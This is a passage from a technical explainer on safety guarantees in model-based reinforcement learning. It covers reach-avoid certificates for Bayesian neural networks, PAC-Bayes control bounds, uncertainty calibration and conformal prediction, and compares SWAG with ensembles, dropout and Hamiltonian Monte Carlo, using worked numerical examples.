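The shares in the table are small even though the networks are tiny. Small shares do not slow sampling much, since a program can redraw each weight separately until it falls within its interval. But the controller no longer uses the original distribution. Truncating a Gaussian at ±0.5 standard deviations reduces its spread to 28 per cent of the original, so the policy for the linear system is close to an ordinary network with fixed weights.

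Lechner and colleagues also sketch, but do not test, how an agent could use a safe box for learning. The agent would explore with policies drawn from the box, compute an improved mean, and move this mean back inside the box if the update had put it outside. The last proof would then cover the new mean. The agent would need a new proof after each update, and proofs in their experiments took up to 15 minutes.

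A designer can reasonably discard unsafe draws from a distribution over policies, because the designer decides which policy runs. Doing the same with a world model would be a mistake, because the real brakes may still fail on ice even if the agent discards every sampled model in which they do. With a Gaussian over the dynamics, the designer should instead measure how much of the probability falls on models in which the agent is safe.

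### Bounding the chance of reaching a goal safely

*Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) computes a lower bound on the probability that an agent enters a goal region within N steps without first entering an unsafe state, a requirement called reach-avoid. The agent's world model has random weights and adds Gaussian noise to each prediction.

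The exact probability follows from working backwards in time. Let V_k(x) be the probability of success from state x at step k. It is 1 if x is in the goal and 0 if x is unsafe. At the last step it is also 0 for every other state. At earlier steps, the value of a safe state outside the goal is

V_k(x) = average of V_{k+1}(x′) over the next states x′ that the model predicts.

This average has no closed form for a neural network, so Wicker and colleagues replace it with a quantity that is easier to compute and never higher. They divide the state space into small cells and, for each cell and step, do the following:

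1. Choose a threshold v, such as the highest success bound among nearby cells at the next step.
2. Draw a weight vector from the posterior and put a small box around it.
3. Calculate the range of next states for every state in the cell, every network in the box and every noise value up to a fixed limit.
4. Keep the box if all the cells in that range have a success bound of at least v at the next step.
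5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for many draws, remove any overlaps, and add up the posterior probability of the boxes kept.

If this total is p, the new bound for the cell is v × p × ηⁿ, where n is the number of state variables and η is the probability that the noise in one variable stays within its limit. Step 3 uses interval arithmetic. For example, a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 times a state between 2 and 2.02 gives a value between 1.8 and 2.222. The program computes such ranges for every layer, which takes about as much computation as running the network four times.

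For example, suppose η is 0.99, as in the experiments, and there are four state variables, so ηⁿ is 0.96. If the boxes that lead from a cell straight into the goal hold 90 per cent of the posterior, the cell's bound is 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.86. A cell one step further away has a bound of 0.75 if 90 per cent of the posterior leads from it to cells like the first. The noise factor alone limits the bound to 0.67 for any state at least ten steps from the goal.

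#### From three state variables to 23

In the 2021 experiments, Wicker and colleagues used world models with one hidden layer of 64 or 128 units and fitted the posterior by a variational method. In the table, the simulated rate is the share of 100 simulated runs that succeeded, and the bound is an average over those runs' starting states. The last two columns show results after they adjusted the policy to raise its bound.

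| Agent | Simulated rate | Bound | Simulated rate, adjusted | Bound, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding puck | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Planar car among obstacles | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Hovercraft | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The runs took place in the learned world model, so the comparison measures how much approximation loosens the bound, not whether the model is accurate. The effect can be severe. In a test with an obstacle between the agent and the goal, the bound was zero for states just behind the obstacle, even though simulated runs passed through them safely.

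The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten cells per variable, a simulated wheeled robot with 23 variables would need 10²³ cells. For this robot, Wicker and colleagues proved only that a single action would probably not move it away from the goal. They note that the world model's uncertainty showed no interpretable pattern and may have been poorly calibrated, yet the method returned high probabilities.

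### Choosing actions that can be proved safe

The extended study, *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023), also uses the backward calculation to build a policy. For each cell and step, the program tries 100 actions and keeps the one with the highest bound. For systems with too many possible actions, it can instead train a neural policy, which is not guaranteed to be the best policy.

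Wicker and colleagues tested this on a puck, described by two position and two velocity variables, in three obstacle layouts. The world model had a single hidden layer of 50 units. They represented its posterior with 250 or 500 networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, rather than with a Gaussian. The table compares the policy from ordinary reinforcement learning with the constructed policy. "Coverage" is the share of states with a bound above zero.

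| Layout | Policy | Success in simulation | Average bound | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | Learned | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| One obstacle | Constructed | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Three obstacles | Learned | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Three obstacles | Constructed | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Zigzag | Learned | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Zigzag | Constructed | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The constructed policies were easier to certify and succeeded more often in simulation. A likely reason is that ordinary training only penalised closeness to an obstacle, and the agent could offset this penalty by moving faster towards the goal.

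Proving safety this way takes a lot of computation for a four-variable problem. Training the model and the first policy took about ten minutes. On 90 processor cores, certification over 50 steps took six hours and constructing a policy took eight. An agent that refits its model every few episodes could not repeat these computations after each refit.

The safety bounds were lower for deeper networks, partly because interval arithmetic overestimates the range of outputs at every layer. With 12 units per layer, the average bound fell from 0.81 for one hidden layer to 0.62 for three. Drawing more weight boxes raised the three-layer average to 0.87 and took 1.5 times as long, so most of the apparent loss came from the calculation rather than the policy. For single-step checks, the method still gave a bound of 0.5 with 48 state dimensions.

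#### A narrower posterior is easier to certify

On the one-obstacle layout, Wicker and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with a second kind of posterior, which the main text calls variational inference but the appendix identifies as SWAG. Epistemic uncertainty was five to ten times lower with this posterior than with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and the average bound for the learned policy was almost twice as high, at 0.40 against 0.21. The success rate in simulation was only slightly higher, at 0.83 against 0.79. The bounds for constructed policies were about equal.

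Wicker and colleagues attribute the higher bound to the known tendency of such approximations to underestimate uncertainty. This is a serious weakness in a certificate, because an overconfident posterior puts most of its probability on networks that agree with each other, so more of it fits into boxes that pass the test. If the posterior shrank to a single network that predicted success, the bound would rise further. The calculation is correct for the given posterior, but it doesn't show that the posterior is right.

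The bound also assumes that the weights are redrawn at every time step. Wicker and colleagues follow a common convention by averaging over the posterior at each step, which makes the backward calculation possible because the future then depends only on the current state. As in rollouts, redrawing the weights can hide an error that would persist in the real system. Suppose half the posterior predicts that a car always drifts left and the other half that it always drifts right, and that ten drifts to the same side end in a crash. With redrawn weights, the probability of a safe ten-step drive is 511/512, or about 99.8 per cent. With fixed weights, every network predicts a crash, so a lower bound that is valid for redrawn weights may not hold for fixed ones.

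### PAC-Bayes control

Another kind of guarantee needs no world model with random weights and does not depend on whether a posterior is accurate. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, consider a robot that has practised in N environments, such as rooms with different arrangements of obstacles, and will work in new ones. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". They choose a Gaussian P₀ over the policy's weights before seeing any environment, and a second Gaussian P afterwards. Let C_train(P) be the average cost in the N training environments of policies drawn from P, where the cost of a run is between 0 and 1, and let C_new(P) be their expected cost in a new environment. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments,

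C_new(P) ≤ C_train(P) + √[(KL(P ‖ P₀) + log(2√N/δ)) / (2N)].

The square root is a margin for the risk that the policy has adapted only to its training rooms. It grows with the divergence between the two Gaussians, because a distribution that has moved far from its starting point may encode details of those rooms. If the divergence is 10, N is 1,000 and δ is 0.01, the logarithm is 8.75 and the margin is √(18.75/2,000), or about 0.10. If 5 per cent of the training runs end in a collision, at most 15 per cent of runs in new rooms will. The margin would be 0.30 with only 100 rooms and 0.03 with 10,000.

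A tighter form of the same theorem limits the divergence between the two collision rates instead of their difference. In this example it lowers the bound from 15 to about 10 per cent. Majumdar and colleagues train with the simpler formula and report the bound from the tighter one.

A divergence of 10 allows little learning. If P has the same variances as P₀, the divergence is half the sum of the squared shifts in the means, measured in standard deviations. Moving one weight by 4.5 standard deviations gives a divergence of about 10, as does moving each of 10,000 weights by 0.045. Moving each of the 10,000 by half a standard deviation gives a divergence of 1,250 and a margin of 0.79, which makes the bound almost worthless. A good P₀ therefore matters, although the bound is valid for any P₀ chosen in advance.

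An overconfident Gaussian weakens the bound, although it would strengthen Wicker and colleagues' reach-avoid certificate. Making P narrower than P₀ increases the divergence between them. If each weight's variance in P is a tenth of its variance in P₀, this adds 0.7 per weight to the divergence, which becomes infinite if P puts all its probability on a single weight vector.

#### Training and tests

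To minimise the bound, the program draws weights from P, runs the policy in the training environments and adjusts the mean and variance of every weight, as in variational training. A collision cost of 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, so the program trains on a smooth substitute and computes the final bound with the real cost. It estimates the average cost over P from many sampled policies and adds a small allowance for sampling error.

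Majumdar and colleagues obtained these guarantees on the expected success rate:

- 87.9 per cent for a simulated ground vehicle that steers around obstacles using a depth sensor, from 1,000 environments.
- 70.6 per cent for a neural network that controls a simulated robot arm and grasps objects, from 2,000 objects.
- 88.6 per cent for a small drone that avoids obstacles, from 1,000 simulated environments.

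They then flew the drone in a netted area with a simulated depth sensor, and it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This is consistent with the guarantee but supports it only weakly, because 18 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent.

#### What the bound requires

The theorem does not require P to be a Bayesian posterior or to describe anyone's uncertainty well. It mainly requires the training and future environments to be independent draws from the same distribution, so a drone trained among trees has no guarantee among power lines. Majumdar and colleagues extend the bound to future environments from a different distribution, whose divergence from the training distribution is at most B, but the basic form of this extension is loose. Even when B = 0 and the policy never collides in training, it permits an expected cost of 0.37.

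The guarantee is an average over environments and over policies drawn from P, so the robot could still crash every time in some particular room. The invariant of Lechner and colleagues rules out any crash, but only if the designer knows the system's dynamics. A cost budget is also an average, which makes it a more natural match for PAC-Bayes. The usual budget is 25 harmful steps in an episode of 1,000, or 0.025 on the required scale from 0 to 1. The margin of 0.10 is four times as large. The tighter form could still certify the policy, because if none of the training runs had any harmful steps, the bound would be 0.019, or 19 steps.

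The program must also run each candidate policy in all the training environments, including candidates that crash. For grasping, a real robot could do this, since a dropped object usually does no harm. Driving and flying require a simulator. If the only simulator is a world model the agent learned from limited data, the theorem's guarantee applies only to the policy's cost in environments simulated by that model, and the proof again does not account for the model's errors.

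## Checking that the uncertainty matches the model's errors

A pessimistic constraint protects the real system only if the true dynamics P are among the models that the agent treats as plausible. If they are, the real cost cannot exceed the highest cost over those models, and a policy that keeps the highest cost within the budget d is safe:

J_c(π, P) ≤ highest J_c(π, f) over all plausible models f ≤ d.

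If the true dynamics are not among the agent's models, the first inequality can fail. The agent therefore needs evidence that the spread of its models is wide enough to cover their errors.

### Two meanings of "well calibrated"

In their work on ActSafe, a successor to LAMBDA, As and colleagues define a well-calibrated model by a bound on its errors. Let z be a state and action, f(z) the true next state before noise, μₙ(z) the model's prediction after n episodes, and σₙ(z) its epistemic standard deviation. The model is well calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

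|μₙ(z) − f(z)| ≤ βₙ σₙ(z)

for every state variable, every z and every episode n. The multiplier βₙ depends on δ and grows with n. The probability δ covers the whole of training, so with δ = 0.05 there is at most a one-in-twenty chance that the bound ever fails anywhere.

For Gaussian processes, As and colleagues establish this property assuming that the true dynamics have a bounded norm in the kernel's function space. For Bayesian neural networks, they cite a recalibration method by Kuleshov and colleagues that is designed to achieve average calibration, a weaker property. A model is calibrated on average if its 95 per cent intervals contain 95 per cent of the outcomes in the test data, and likewise for every other percentage.

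Average coverage can hide errors that matter for safety. Suppose a car spends 90 per cent of its time on straight roads and 10 per cent on bends. If the model's 95 per cent intervals contain the next state every time on the straights but only half the time on the bends, the overall share is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so the model passes the average test. ActSafe's definition would require a β large enough to cover the errors on the bends too.

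### Where the errors come from

A Gaussian over weights covers only one peak of the posterior. It leaves out other networks that fit the data equally well, so its spread is usually too narrow. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) combined several such approximations from separate training runs and found that this generally improved calibration by a significant margin.

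A wrong model class also makes the spread too narrow, because more data shrinks the posterior but does not remove the model's systematic error. In *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) tested an agent that repeatedly chose among several options, predicting each option's reward with a linear model whose weights had a Gaussian posterior. On synthetic data with truly linear rewards, correcting the model's calibration made no difference, and the total reward was 1,210 either way. On census data, which a linear model fitted poorly, the correction raised the reward from 208 to 604 out of a possible 1,200. Bayesian linear regression has an exactly Gaussian posterior, so the miscalibration probably came from the linear model and not from a poor approximation to the posterior.

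The agent's data come from earlier policies, so the model can also be much less accurate in states that a new policy reaches. Planning also favours actions whose cost the model underestimates, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls model exploitation. Errors can therefore be larger under the new policy than on the old data, and the spread of the model's predictions is too narrow unless it increases enough in the new states.

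Errors also compound over a rollout, because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction. If the model misses each next state by at most ε, and one step of the dynamics magnifies a difference between two states by at most a factor L, the error after H steps is at most

ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, this bound is 0.32 after 15 steps and 11.6 after 50. With L = 0.9, it never exceeds 0.1. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert and Pister, 2022) also found, on simulated and real data, that the system's own dynamics influenced the size of long-run errors more than data collection or training did.

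The errors of each sampled network compound too, so the spread between networks also grows. But if the spread is half as wide as it should be at the first step and grows at the same rate as the model's error, it is still half as wide as it should be after 50 steps, and the shortfall is more than 1,000 times as large in absolute terms. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, recommends short rollouts that start from many points along real trajectories. Shorter rollouts leave more of the cost for a critic to estimate, and the critic has errors of its own. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several remedies for compounding errors and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

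Other errors widen the spread. For example, SWAG's uncertainty estimate includes steady drift in the weights, and simulating a single rollout per network adds noise to the cost estimates. In a test, these errors can cancel out errors that narrow the spread, but the two may no longer cancel when the agent reaches new states.

### Tests on held-out transitions

The simplest test uses recorded transitions that played no part in training. For each one, the program computes the standardised error

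e = (s′ − μ) / σ

where s′ is the observed next state and σ combines the epistemic and aleatoric standard deviations. The noise belongs in σ because s′ contains it. If the model is calibrated, these errors have a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1. A standard deviation of 1.5 means that typical errors are half as large again as predicted.

Malik and colleagues also plot a reliability curve, which shows the share of outcomes that fall below the model's p-quantile for several probabilities p. A calibrated model gives a straight diagonal line. Seligmann and colleagues use a signed calibration error. For predictions of a quantity, this is the share of outcomes inside each interval minus the share that should be there, averaged over several intervals. A negative value means that the model is mostly overconfident, which is the dangerous direction for a safety constraint. The signed error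 can be zero for a model that is overconfident in some states and underconfident in others, so Seligmann and colleagues also report the unsigned error.

All of these measures average over the test data. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) shows that such a test can give a perfect result even when the predicted uncertainty is unrelated to the errors. The predicted uncertainty can even be backwards. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 1 in familiar states and 3 in unfamiliar ones, but the model predicts 3 and 1. A correction fitted to the test data can make outcomes fall within the predicted ranges as often as they should overall, but the model will still be more confident in the unfamiliar states, where its errors are larger.

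Levi and colleagues instead sort the predictions by their standard deviation, divide them into groups, and compare the predicted and actual error within each group. In the example, the group with a predicted standard deviation of 1 would have an actual error of 3, which would expose the fault. They also measure how much the predicted standard deviations vary, because a model that predicts the same uncertainty everywhere can pass the grouped test even though its uncertainty doesn't indicate which states are unfamiliar.

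### Tests on whole rollouts

In a one-step test, noise can hide a model's underestimate of its epistemic error. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the epistemic error a standard deviation of 0.3, but the model predicts only 0.1 for the epistemic part. The total standard deviation is 1.04, and the model predicts 1.00. Telling these apart reliably takes more than 1,000 transitions. Suppose instead that the same epistemic error recurs at each of 100 steps and the effects add up. Its standard deviation grows to 30, but the noise is independent at each step, so its standard deviation grows only to 10. The total is then 31.6 and the model predicts 14.1, a difference that is easy to detect.

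To test rollouts, the program simulates one rollout in each of five sampled networks, starting from a recorded state and using the robot's recorded actions. It then adds up the predicted costs in each rollout. If the recorded total behaves like one more draw from the same distribution, it will be the highest of the six totals about one time in six. If it is the highest in 40 of 60 episodes, the networks are underestimating the cost or the spread of their predictions is too narrow. A rate slightly above one in six is weak evidence of a fault, because episodes on the same system share the same dynamics and their errors tend to occur together.

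### Rescaling the uncertainty

If the standardised errors have a standard deviation of 1.5, the simplest repair is to multiply every predicted standard deviation by 1.5. Suppose a model predicts that a car will stop after 20 metres, with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and there is a wall at 25 metres. The mean plus two standard deviations is 24 metres, so the agent accepts the plan. After the repair, the standard deviation is 3 metres and the mean plus two standard deviations is 26 metres, so the agent rejects the plan.

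Levi and colleagues choose the factor that gives a separate recalibration set the highest probability. For Gaussian predictions, this factor is the square root of the average squared standardised error. In their tests on locating objects in photographs, it worked about as well as a much more complex correction.

An engineer can also rescale the Gaussian over weights. In a linearised network, the epistemic variance of an output is gᵀΣg, so multiplying the covariance Σ by 1.5² = 2.25 multiplies the epistemic standard deviation by 1.5 for every input. The total standard deviation grows by the same factor only if the noise is negligible. Suppose the epistemic variance is 1 and the noise variance is 3, so the total standard deviation is 2, but it should be 3 to match the errors. Multiplying Σ by 2.25 raises the total variance only to 2.25 + 3 = 5.25, a standard deviation of 2.3. If the noise estimate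 is right, Σ must be multiplied by 6 to give the required total variance of 6 + 3 = 9. If the agent samples full networks instead of linearising, a wider Gaussian may also include networks that fit the data badly, so the engineer must repeat the test after rescaling.

A single factor also fails in states unlike the test data, because it scales the uncertainty equally in every state. In the two-sensor example, SWAG gives a standard deviation of 0.57 for the familiar reading (3, 3), where the correct value is 0.66. Test data in which the sensors agree would therefore suggest a factor of about 1.15. Such data can't show that this factor is far too small for the unfamiliar reading (3, −3), where it raises SWAG's value from 0.33 to 0.38 but the correct value is 4.2.

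### Recalibration during learning

Kuleshov and colleagues' method learns a function R that converts the model's probabilities into observed frequencies. If only 80 per cent of outcomes fall below the model's 90 per cent quantile, then R(0.9) = 0.8, and the corrected 90 per cent quantile is higher than the model's. Malik and colleagues added this step to the usual training loop. After each round of real experience, the agent sets aside some transitions, trains its world model on the rest and fits R to those it set aside.

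Malik and colleagues recalibrated the ensembles of Chua and colleagues on three simulated control tasks, none of which had a safety constraint. The recalibrated agent did at least as well as the original on all three, and in the running-robot task it needed half as many samples to match the previous best result. The paper discusses safety only briefly, noting that an agent is more likely to enter a failure state if it relies on a miscalibrated interval.

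They also prove that, when states are discrete, a policy has the same value under calibrated dynamics as under the true ones. But they define the value as an average over the states the policy visits, so for a new policy the model must be calibrated on data the agent has not yet collected. The result also concerns expected values, whereas a pessimistic constraint depends on the upper end of the cost distribution.

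Recalibration is also awkward to combine with sampled networks, because R changes the combined prediction but not the weights, so the five networks would still predict the same five costs. Malik and colleagues apply R to the ensemble's combined prediction at every step and then draw the next state from the result, which has the same drawback as redrawing the weights at every step. They also correct each state variable separately, and a joint correction would be computationally intractable without further approximations.

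### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds intervals from past errors and does not need a correct posterior. For example, if a model has made 99 predictions on calibration data and we want an interval that misses at most 5 per cent of the time, we sort the absolute errors and call the 95th smallest S. The interval for a new prediction ŷ runs from ŷ − S to ŷ + S. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The probability that it is among the 95 smallest, and that the interval therefore contains the true value, is 0.95.

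The method works with any model, including one with Gaussian weights. Dividing each error by the predicted standard deviation before sorting makes the interval wider where the model is less certain. The predicted standard deviations then determine the relative widths of the intervals, and the past errors determine their overall scale.

Exchangeability fails when the agent changes its policy. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, address this by adjusting the interval after every prediction. Let α be the target miss rate and αₜ the rate used to build the interval at step t. The update is

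αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next interval. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.005, the step size in their experiments, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.00475 and a hit raises it by 0.00025, so it takes 19 hits to undo one miss.

Gibbs and Candès prove that, for any sequence of data, the miss rate over T steps differs from α by at most

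(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η) / (Tη).

The proof first shows that αₜ stays between −η and 1 + η. If αₜ falls below zero, the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ exceeds one, the interval is empty and must miss, so αₜ falls. Because αₜ stays in this range, the sum of its updates is bounded, and so is the gap between the number of misses and αT.

With the same settings and α₁ = 0.05, the bound is 191/T. After 300 steps it is 0.64, which guarantees almost nothing, and guaranteeing a miss rate within one percentage point of the target takes about 19,000 steps. The guarantee also allows misses to cluster. Starting from αₜ = 0.05, the interval could miss 11 times in a row, all on the same wet bend, before it became infinitely wide.

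Later methods adapt faster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) also bounds the miss rate over shorter periods, but this bound assumes that the probability of a miss changes smoothly as the interval widens. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises past errors as new data arrive, but its coverage guarantee is still for the long run.

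### Conformal margins and control barrier functions

Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, use adaptive conformal prediction to decide which actions are safe. They start from a function h(x) that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a robot that must stay at least 0.6 units from the centre of an obstacle, h can be its squared distance minus 0.36. A control barrier function is an h for which the controller enforces

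h(x′) ≥ (1 − a) h(x)

at every step, where x′ is the next state and a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5, the robot can lose at most half of its remaining margin in one step. If h starts at zero or above and the condition always holds, h never becomes negative.

The robot must predict x′ with a learned model, so Zhou and colleagues add a margin S for prediction error. Let B be the predicted value of h(x′) − (1 − a)h(x). They compute S by applying adaptive conformal prediction to B's errors at earlier steps, and require B ≥ S. Among the actions that satisfy this condition, the controller picks the one closest to the planner's choice.

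In one version, the unknown part of the dynamics was a linear model on 200 fixed features, with a Gaussian over its weights. The planner drew weights from this Gaussian to explore, but the safety margin came from past errors, not from the Gaussian's spread. In simulation, the robot hit the obstacle when it used an ordinary barrier function and avoided it when it used the conformal margin. The method also kept a pendulum within its limits when the assumed mass and length were 20 per cent too high. Over ten learning runs of 50 episodes each, the lowest h on the obstacle task averaged 0.009, which puts the robot about 0.007 units outside the forbidden circle. The tests did not include a neural network or a real machine.

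Zhou and colleagues state that the barrier condition holds with probability at least 1 − α at each step. Their proof relies on conformal prediction, whose per-step guarantee requires exchangeable errors, but they use the adaptive version because the errors may not be exchangeable. Without exchangeability, the theorem of Gibbs and Candès applies only to the share of misses over a long run. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) also describes adaptive conformal inference as controlling long-run coverage.

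An interval that misses the true value doesn't always lead to harm, because the error may be in the safe direction or the robot may have margin left. But even a true 95 per cent guarantee at each step would allow 15 misses on average over an episode of 300 steps. If the interval becomes infinitely wide, no action can satisfy the safety condition, and the controller needs some other safe response.

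### Measured failures under distribution shift

Mitros and Mac Namee (2019), in *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation*, compared SWAG with ordinary training for three image networks on three datasets. On familiar kinds of images, SWAG had a lower calibration error in eight of the nine combinations of network and dataset. They then trained the networks on five of the ten classes in each dataset and measured how well the networks' uncertainty separated those classes from the other five. SWAG did better in only four of the nine combinations, and in one its separation score was less than half that of ordinary training. Mitros and Mac Namee conclude that the results favour Bayesian networks overall, but concede that the evidence is not clear-cut. SWAG's results show that better calibration on familiar data does not ensure better detection of unfamiliar data. The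 paper describes SWAG with only a diagonal covariance, so the full method might have done better.

Seligmann and colleagues tested more realistic shifts, using six image and text datasets from practical applications. When they adapted large pretrained language models to new tasks, SWAG had the best calibration, but a variational method with Gaussian weights in the last layer was much more accurate. On a seventh dataset, much of the drop in performance came from batch normalisation rather than the shift in the data. A world model that uses batch normalisation could therefore fail a calibration test for reasons unrelated to its distribution over weights. These studies tested predictions on fixed datasets, whereas an agent's policy affects which states it meets next.

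### Rare events

Even with plenty of relevant data, a Gaussian can underestimate the probability of rare outcomes. In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) fitted Gaussians to the paths of cars on German motorways and counted how often real cars left the predicted region. They made the task easier by giving the model each driver's target lane and testing it only in situations similar to the training data. The Gaussian may be adequate for risk levels of 1 per cent and above, but it was highly inaccurate below that. Mixtures of up to four Gaussians did no better at low risk levels.

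Driving needs far lower risk levels. A risk of 0.1 per cent in every ten seconds means a violation about every three hours, and Cheng and colleagues argue for a level of one in 100 million. Testing directly for a risk that low is impractical. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a risk is below 1 per cent takes about 300 independent trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in 100 million takes about 300 million. Cheng and colleagues estimate that learning accurate bounds at that level without assuming a Gaussian would take trillions of kilometres of driving data.

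That finding concerns Gaussian distributions over outcomes, not over weights. Networks drawn from a Gaussian over weights can together predict a distribution with heavier tails than any one of them predicts alone. But if each network outputs a Gaussian, the tails are heavier only while the networks' predictions differ. As data accumulate and the distribution over weights narrows, the combined prediction approaches a single Gaussian, which still gives too little probability to a sudden swerve.

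## Comparison with ensembles and other Bayesian neural networks

A Gaussian fitted around one trained network covers only networks close to it, although very different networks may fit the same data. Suppose a car's data include only two stopping distances, 5 metres at 10 metres per second and 20 metres at 20 metres per second. A straight line and a quadratic curve both fit these points exactly, but at 40 metres per second the line predicts 50 metres and the curve 80. The networks that represent the two functions may lie far apart in weight space, so a Gaussian around the first may give almost no probability to the second. Deep ensembles, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and mixtures of Gaussians can include both. Monte Carlo dropout also starts from a single trained network, but varies it by randomly switching off units.

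### How the alternatives work

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five, with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Each network trains separately, and the trained networks serve as samples. Some designers also use bootstrapping, which gives each member its own resampled copy of the data. Drawing N examples with replacement from a dataset of N includes about 63 per cent of the distinct examples, so members train on overlapping but different data. However, neither method guarantees that the members' predictions will differ. In the car example, all five could learn the straight line.

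Monte Carlo dropout switches off randomly chosen units of one trained network each time it makes a prediction. Suppose the last hidden layer's units contribute a₁, a₂, … to the predicted cost, and each unit stays on with probability p. After rescaling to keep the average the same, the prediction has variance

(1 − p)/p × (a₁² + a₂² + …).

If ten units each contribute 2 to a predicted cost of 20, and dropout keeps each unit with probability p = 0.7, the standard deviation of the prediction is 4.1. The formula for this standard deviation does not include the amount of data. If training on 1,000 transitions and on 100,000 led to the same weights, dropout would give the same uncertainty in both cases, whereas a posterior would be narrower with the larger dataset.

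Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is L(θ), the negative log posterior. To produce one sample, the program does the following:

1. Give the ball a random velocity v.
2. Simulate its frictionless motion in small steps, computing the gradient of L over the whole dataset at each one.
3. Compare the total energy E = L(θ) + ½‖v‖² before and after the motion.
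4. Accept the new position with probability min(1, exp(E_before − E_after)), and otherwise keep the old one.

Over a long enough run, the samples follow the posterior whatever its shape. But with 100 small steps per sample, 500 samples take 50,000 passes through the data, while ordinary training might take 300. The chain may also need a very long time to cross from one peak of the posterior to another. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that sampling takes less computation, but they assume that each chain starts from a good solution.

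MultiSWAG trains several networks separately and fits a SWAG Gaussian around each. It draws a network by picking one of the Gaussians at random and sampling from it. This mixture of Gaussians can represent both the line and the curve, as well as small variations on each.

### The two-sensor model again

In the two-sensor model, training never changes the difference between the two weights, so each ensemble member keeps the difference it started with. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1, as in the prior, the members' predictions for the unfamiliar reading (3, −3) have a standard deviation of 3√2, or about 4.2, the same as under the posterior.

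| Method | Familiar reading (3, 3) | Unfamiliar reading (3, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.66 | 4.2 |
| SWAG | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Ensemble, starting weights with s.d. 1 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Ensemble, starting weights with s.d. 0.1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| MultiSWAG, starting weights with s.d. 1 | 0.57 | 4.3 |

The ensemble has no spread on the familiar reading because every member learns the same sum. Bootstrapping would restore some spread. SWAG is instead overconfident on the unfamiliar reading, which is the more dangerous of the two errors. MultiSWAG's uncertainty is close to the correct value on both readings. Long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs would reproduce the exact posterior. Dropout applied to the two inputs would give both readings the same uncertainty, since its formula depends only on the squares of the inputs' contributions.

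The ensemble's good result depends on the size of its starting weights, which few engineers choose with uncertainty in mind. With smaller starting weights, the spread of its predictions on the unfamiliar reading falls to a tenth of the correct value. If training lasts long enough, weight decay shrinks the differences between members to zero, so the predictions have no spread even where the ensemble has no data. Pulling each member towards its own starting weights instead of towards zero would prevent this.

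### Is SWAG cheaper?

The table compares typical settings. A "weight vector" is one complete copy of the network's weights.

| Method | Training runs | Weight vectors stored | Cost of one more network | Regions of weight space covered | Use in constrained reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG, K = 20 | 1 | 22 | About 20 multiplications per weight | One | LAMBDA |
| Deep ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | Another training run | Up to five | CERL, ActSafe, larger SBSRL tasks |
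| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | A random mask | One | Collision predictors |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 500 samples | 1 long chain | 500 | Many passes through the data | One or a few | Reach-avoid certificates |
| MultiSWAG, five Gaussians | 5 | 110 | About 20 multiplications per weight | Up to five | No well-known example |

SWAG takes less computation to train than an ensemble but more storage. For a network with a million weights, SWAG needs 88 megabytes and five ensemble members need 20. Reducing K to 3 would make the storage equal but leave the Gaussian with only three deviations. The gap in memory is smaller during training, because an optimiser such as Adam holds four vectors for each network: the weights, their gradient and two running averages. Five networks trained at once need 20 vectors, and one network with SWAG needs 26.

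The extra training runs matter less when the agent spends most of its training time on other computation. Suppose fitting one world model takes 30 per cent of an agent's training time, and rollouts and policy updates take the rest. Fitting five models one after another would make training 0.7 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as long. Small models can be trained in parallel on one graphics processor, which reduces the time but not the total computation.

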